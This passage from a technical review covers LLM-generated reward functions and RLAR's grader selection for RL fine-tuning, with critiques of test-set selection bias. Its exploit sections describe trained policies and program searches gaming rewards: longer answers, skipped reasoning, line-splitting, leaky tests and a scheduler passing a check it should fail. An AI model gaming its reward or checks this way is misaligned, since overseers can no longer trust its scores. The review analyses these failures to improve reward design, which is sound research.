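In May 2026, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, applied a search like Eureka's to GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters. One round goes as follows:

1. Kimi K2, a much larger language model, receives 20 training questions with their answers and writes ten reward functions.
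2. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment for untrusted code, screens each function. It blocks most imports and built-in commands, and checks that a trial call returns the right number of scores.
3. Each function that passes trains a fresh copy of the policy for 500 steps. Its score is added to three fixed base rewards, two for the answer's format and one for the correct number.
4. The system tests each policy on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and ranks the functions by the results.
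5. The ranking goes into Kimi K2's next prompt, which asks for functions that cover something new.

Kimi K2 receives the names, descriptions and scores of earlier functions but no training curves, so it gets less information from each run than GPT-4 did in Eureka.

Five rounds produced 50 candidate reward functions. Each training run took 40 to 50 minutes on one consumer graphics card, because the team compressed the model and trained only a small set of added weights. The search took about 40 hours. Another 11 runs tested seven combinations of functions, two controls and two repeats with new random seeds.

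The table gives the share of test questions answered correctly. The last column also counts correct numbers outside the required format.

| Functions added to the base rewards | Correct | Correct in any format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | – |
| Best single function | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Best three | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Best five | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| One from each round | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Five at random | 2.4% | – |

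Ahmadi and colleagues rank by F1, which they chose to balance correctness against format. Under their definitions, however, F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the share of correct answers, so it always gives the same ranking as accuracy. The best ensemble's F1 was 0.795, compared with 0.609 for the base rewards alone.

The best single function gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, regardless of the answer. This works because a base reward already checks the numerical answer.

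Some of the gain is probably due to format. The best three functions score lower than the best five under strict scoring, but the difference disappears when answers in any format are accepted. The untrained model can also score higher than any of these policies under other conditions. NVIDIA's copy of Meta's model card lists 77.7% on GSM8K for the untrained model with eight worked examples in the prompt. ModelCloud's *Llama3.2 1B Instruct*, a page that also covers the larger model, lists 72.9% to 77.9% for compressed versions. The prompts differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but the search may have done more to recover ability that the new answer format suppressed than to teach the model mathematics. Testing the untrained model with the search's own prompt would help settle this.

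It is also unclear how much the ranking helped Kimi K2. The average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last, but a single failed function can lower the average of ten by more than that. The random control, which Ahmadi and colleagues cite as evidence for the value of ranked feedback, used five functions from the same search, so it tests the selection of functions and not the feedback that produced them. The draw also included the worst of all 50 functions. About 72% of random draws would have avoided all three functions that ruined training, so one draw is weak evidence. A better control would have Kimi K2 write 50 functions without seeing any results.

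### Choosing on the test set

The search ranks its candidates on the same test questions used for the final results, so the winner's score is likely to be too high, as with the best score $B(n)$ in a robot search.

With 1,319 questions, a score near 65% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If 50 functions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 3 points too high on average. The real bias from the choice of questions is probably smaller, because every policy answers the same ones. Luck in training adds to the bias. When the team retrained the best combination with two new seeds, it scored 65.2% and 62.7%, on average two points below the original run.

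A bias of a few points is too small to explain the 22-point gain over the base rewards, but it is larger than the differences between the best combinations. The published confidence interval of 63.5% to 68.6% doesn't account for this bias. Repeating the training corrects for chance variation between runs but not for the choice of questions, because the new policies were tested on the same questions.

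The test scores also influence which functions Kimi K2 writes next, so the later functions are not independent of the test. Kimi K2 can't put the answers into its code, though, because it never sees the test questions.

Ahmadi and colleagues could have avoided all this without extra training. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, and a run of 500 steps with a batch size of four uses at most 2,000 of them. They could have ranked the functions on 1,000 of the remaining questions and kept the test set for the final evaluation. They leave other benchmarks to future work.

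### Would an ordering check have helped?

The untrained model already gets some questions right, so a search could apply a check like CARD's before the first training run. This check might catch reward functions like the three that ruined training.

From the base rewards, a correct answer in the right format earns 8 points, a near miss within 10% of the correct number earns 5.9, and an answer further than 20% off earns 3.5. The failed functions changed these totals in different ways:

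- One adds 3 points for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters and subtracts 1 otherwise. A correct answer with longer reasoning then earns 7, while a near miss with short reasoning earns 8.9. The trained policy got 9.4% of questions right.
- Another subtracts 1 point if the reasoning contains the correct number and adds 1 if it doesn't. It was meant to prevent copying, but most sound reasoning ends with the answer. A correct answer with such reasoning earns 7 and a near miss 6.9. Accuracy was 5.5%.
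- The worst adds 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and less for a correct answer with more. The policy learned to write almost no reasoning and guess a number. Accuracy was 3.0%.

An ordering check could catch the first function if the stored answers included enough short ones that were almost right. The second would probably pass, and the third would certainly pass because it gives its bonus only to correct answers. Ahmadi and colleagues attribute all three failures to penalties that ignore correctness, but that doesn't fit the third function, which ranks answers in the right order. In that case, the policy learned to give short answers before it could solve the problems that way, because short answers were the easiest thing to learn.

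### RLAR: choosing a grader for each question

A general-purpose assistant has to answer many kinds of question, and no single reward function suits them all. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, published in March, use a large model to choose how to grade each question instead of grading the answers itself. The system keeps a library of reward tools, which at first contains only one general reward model, a network trained to score answers. For each question, it works as follows:

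1. A router, run by GPT-5, decides whether the library has a suitable tool. If so, it selects one.
2. If not, an agent looks for one. For matters of taste, such as chat, it searches the model-sharing site Hugging Face for a small reward model, downloads it and writes the code to run it. For tasks with checkable answers, it plans up to five checks and writes the best one as a Python program.
3. The system checks that new code runs and that a downloaded model's description agrees with its documentation. Tools that pass join the library.

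Feng and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and chat. They compared RLAR with fixed reward models, GPT-5 grading every answer, and rewards that people chose for each type of task.

| | GPT-5 as grader | RLAR |
|---|---|---|
| API tokens | 120 million | 23.7 million |
| GPU-hours | 288 | 72 |
| Average score, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.9 | 41.7 |
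| Average score, Qwen3-8B | 45.9 | 47.2 |

RLAR used 80% fewer tokens and 75% fewer GPU-hours than grading with GPT-5. At the token price assumed earlier, the token bill falls from $1,200 to $237. In the GPT-5 run, the GPUs probably spent much of their time waiting for grades. The team also kept eight other GPUs for running reward models. If RLAR's 72 GPU-hours exclude these and they ran throughout, its total would be 144 GPU-hours, which is half the GPT-5 total instead of a quarter.

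RLAR's reported improvements of 10.4% for Llama and 61.9% for Qwen are relative to the untrained models. Its lead over training with GPT-5's grades is only 5% and 3%, respectively, so its main advantage is lower cost. But Plesner and colleagues cut grading costs by about 99% just by using a cheaper grader. RLAR also beat one small model that writes critiques, but that model dates from 2024, and a current one such as Gemma 4 would be a harder test.

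#### How well the selector chooses

To test the choice of tools separately, Feng and colleagues used 400 items from RewardBench-V2, each with one good answer and three worse ones. For each item, a selector had to pick, from 50 reward models, one that would score the good answer clearly higher than the others. The selector succeeded on 90.44% of items with GPT-5.1. Always using the best single model gave 87.19%, and picking at random gave 78.39%. A perfect selector would have reached 93.47%, since no model got the remaining items right.

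The selector therefore closed about half of the gap between the best single model and a perfect choice, a gain of about 13 items. With GPT-4o as the selector, the gain was only about four items.

#### How much of it is reward code

RLAR's agent wrote 118 programs, of which 112 ran. But 96.4% of calls during training went to downloaded reward models, and more than half to a single one, according to an appendix. By that count, RLAR mostly routes questions to existing models and rarely uses reward code.

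This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where about half of training questions involve mathematics or programming and removing the written programs clearly lowered scores on both. The appendix also describes other datasets, including essays and summaries, so the count may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

### Exploits in text

Feng and colleagues looked for two kinds of exploit in the trained models, the first involving answer format. The models were told to put four hash marks before their answers to GSM8K questions and a box around their answers to another set of mathematics questions. Qwen models trained with any of three fixed reward models used the box for both sets, and scored zero on GSM8K because they ignored the instruction, not because they couldn't do the arithmetic. With RLAR, the score was 93.7%.

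The second exploit is writing long answers, which models that grade text tend to favour. Feng and colleagues put the extra length from GPT-5's grades at 30%, but their averages show a larger gap, with answers 48% longer than under RLAR for Qwen and 43% longer for Llama. Both results come from ordinary training, so they don't show how well RLAR would withstand a deliberate attempt to fool it.

The best function from the mathematics search counts lines, which leaves it open to the same exploit. Ahmadi and colleagues found that correct answers had more lines than wrong ones (6.5 against 5.5) and more arithmetic per line, and concluded that the policy wasn't padding its reasoning with empty lines. But the function ignores empty lines, so adding them would not have raised the reward, while breaking one sentence into three lines would have. The researchers acknowledge that their audit doesn't rule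 out subtler exploits.

Unlike robot reward code, RLAR relies partly on documentation, which anyone can write, to choose reward models. Feng and colleagues warn that a misleading description could get a poor model into the library.

#### Cheap checks and their gaps

Robot reward code gets exact positions from the simulator, but a success check may still ignore how the robot reached its goal. In mathematics, comparing the final number with the correct answer takes little compute and is nearly exact, but it doesn't check the reasoning. Chat responses have no comparable check, so a model has to judge them.

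Programming is in between, because tests take little compute to run but can accept wrong programs. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured this on a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Zhang could not know before training which errors a policy would learn, but could find the tasks that accepted wrong programs by sampling 16 answers per task from the untrained model and rerunning them on about 100 extra tests. This audit predicted where training would reward wrong answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs.

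However, after 400 training steps, models trained with the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks than models trained with the extra tests. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, but a larger model or a longer run could exploit gaps in the original tests more.

A search over many programs is also more likely to find such a gap. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three program-search methods up to 40 times each on several tasks. On a scheduling task, two of the 40 runs of one method found programs that scheduled only one of 100 transactions. The validity check did not count the transactions, so the best of these programs scored about four times as high as any earlier result.

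For tasks that need both a program and a model as judges, *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends having the program check every rule that code can check exactly, and giving no credit from the model if that check fails. If the two scores are added instead, a polished answer that breaks a rule can earn more than a plain one that follows it. For a robot, the equivalent would be to ignore the video score whenever the simulator shows that the wrong drawer is open.
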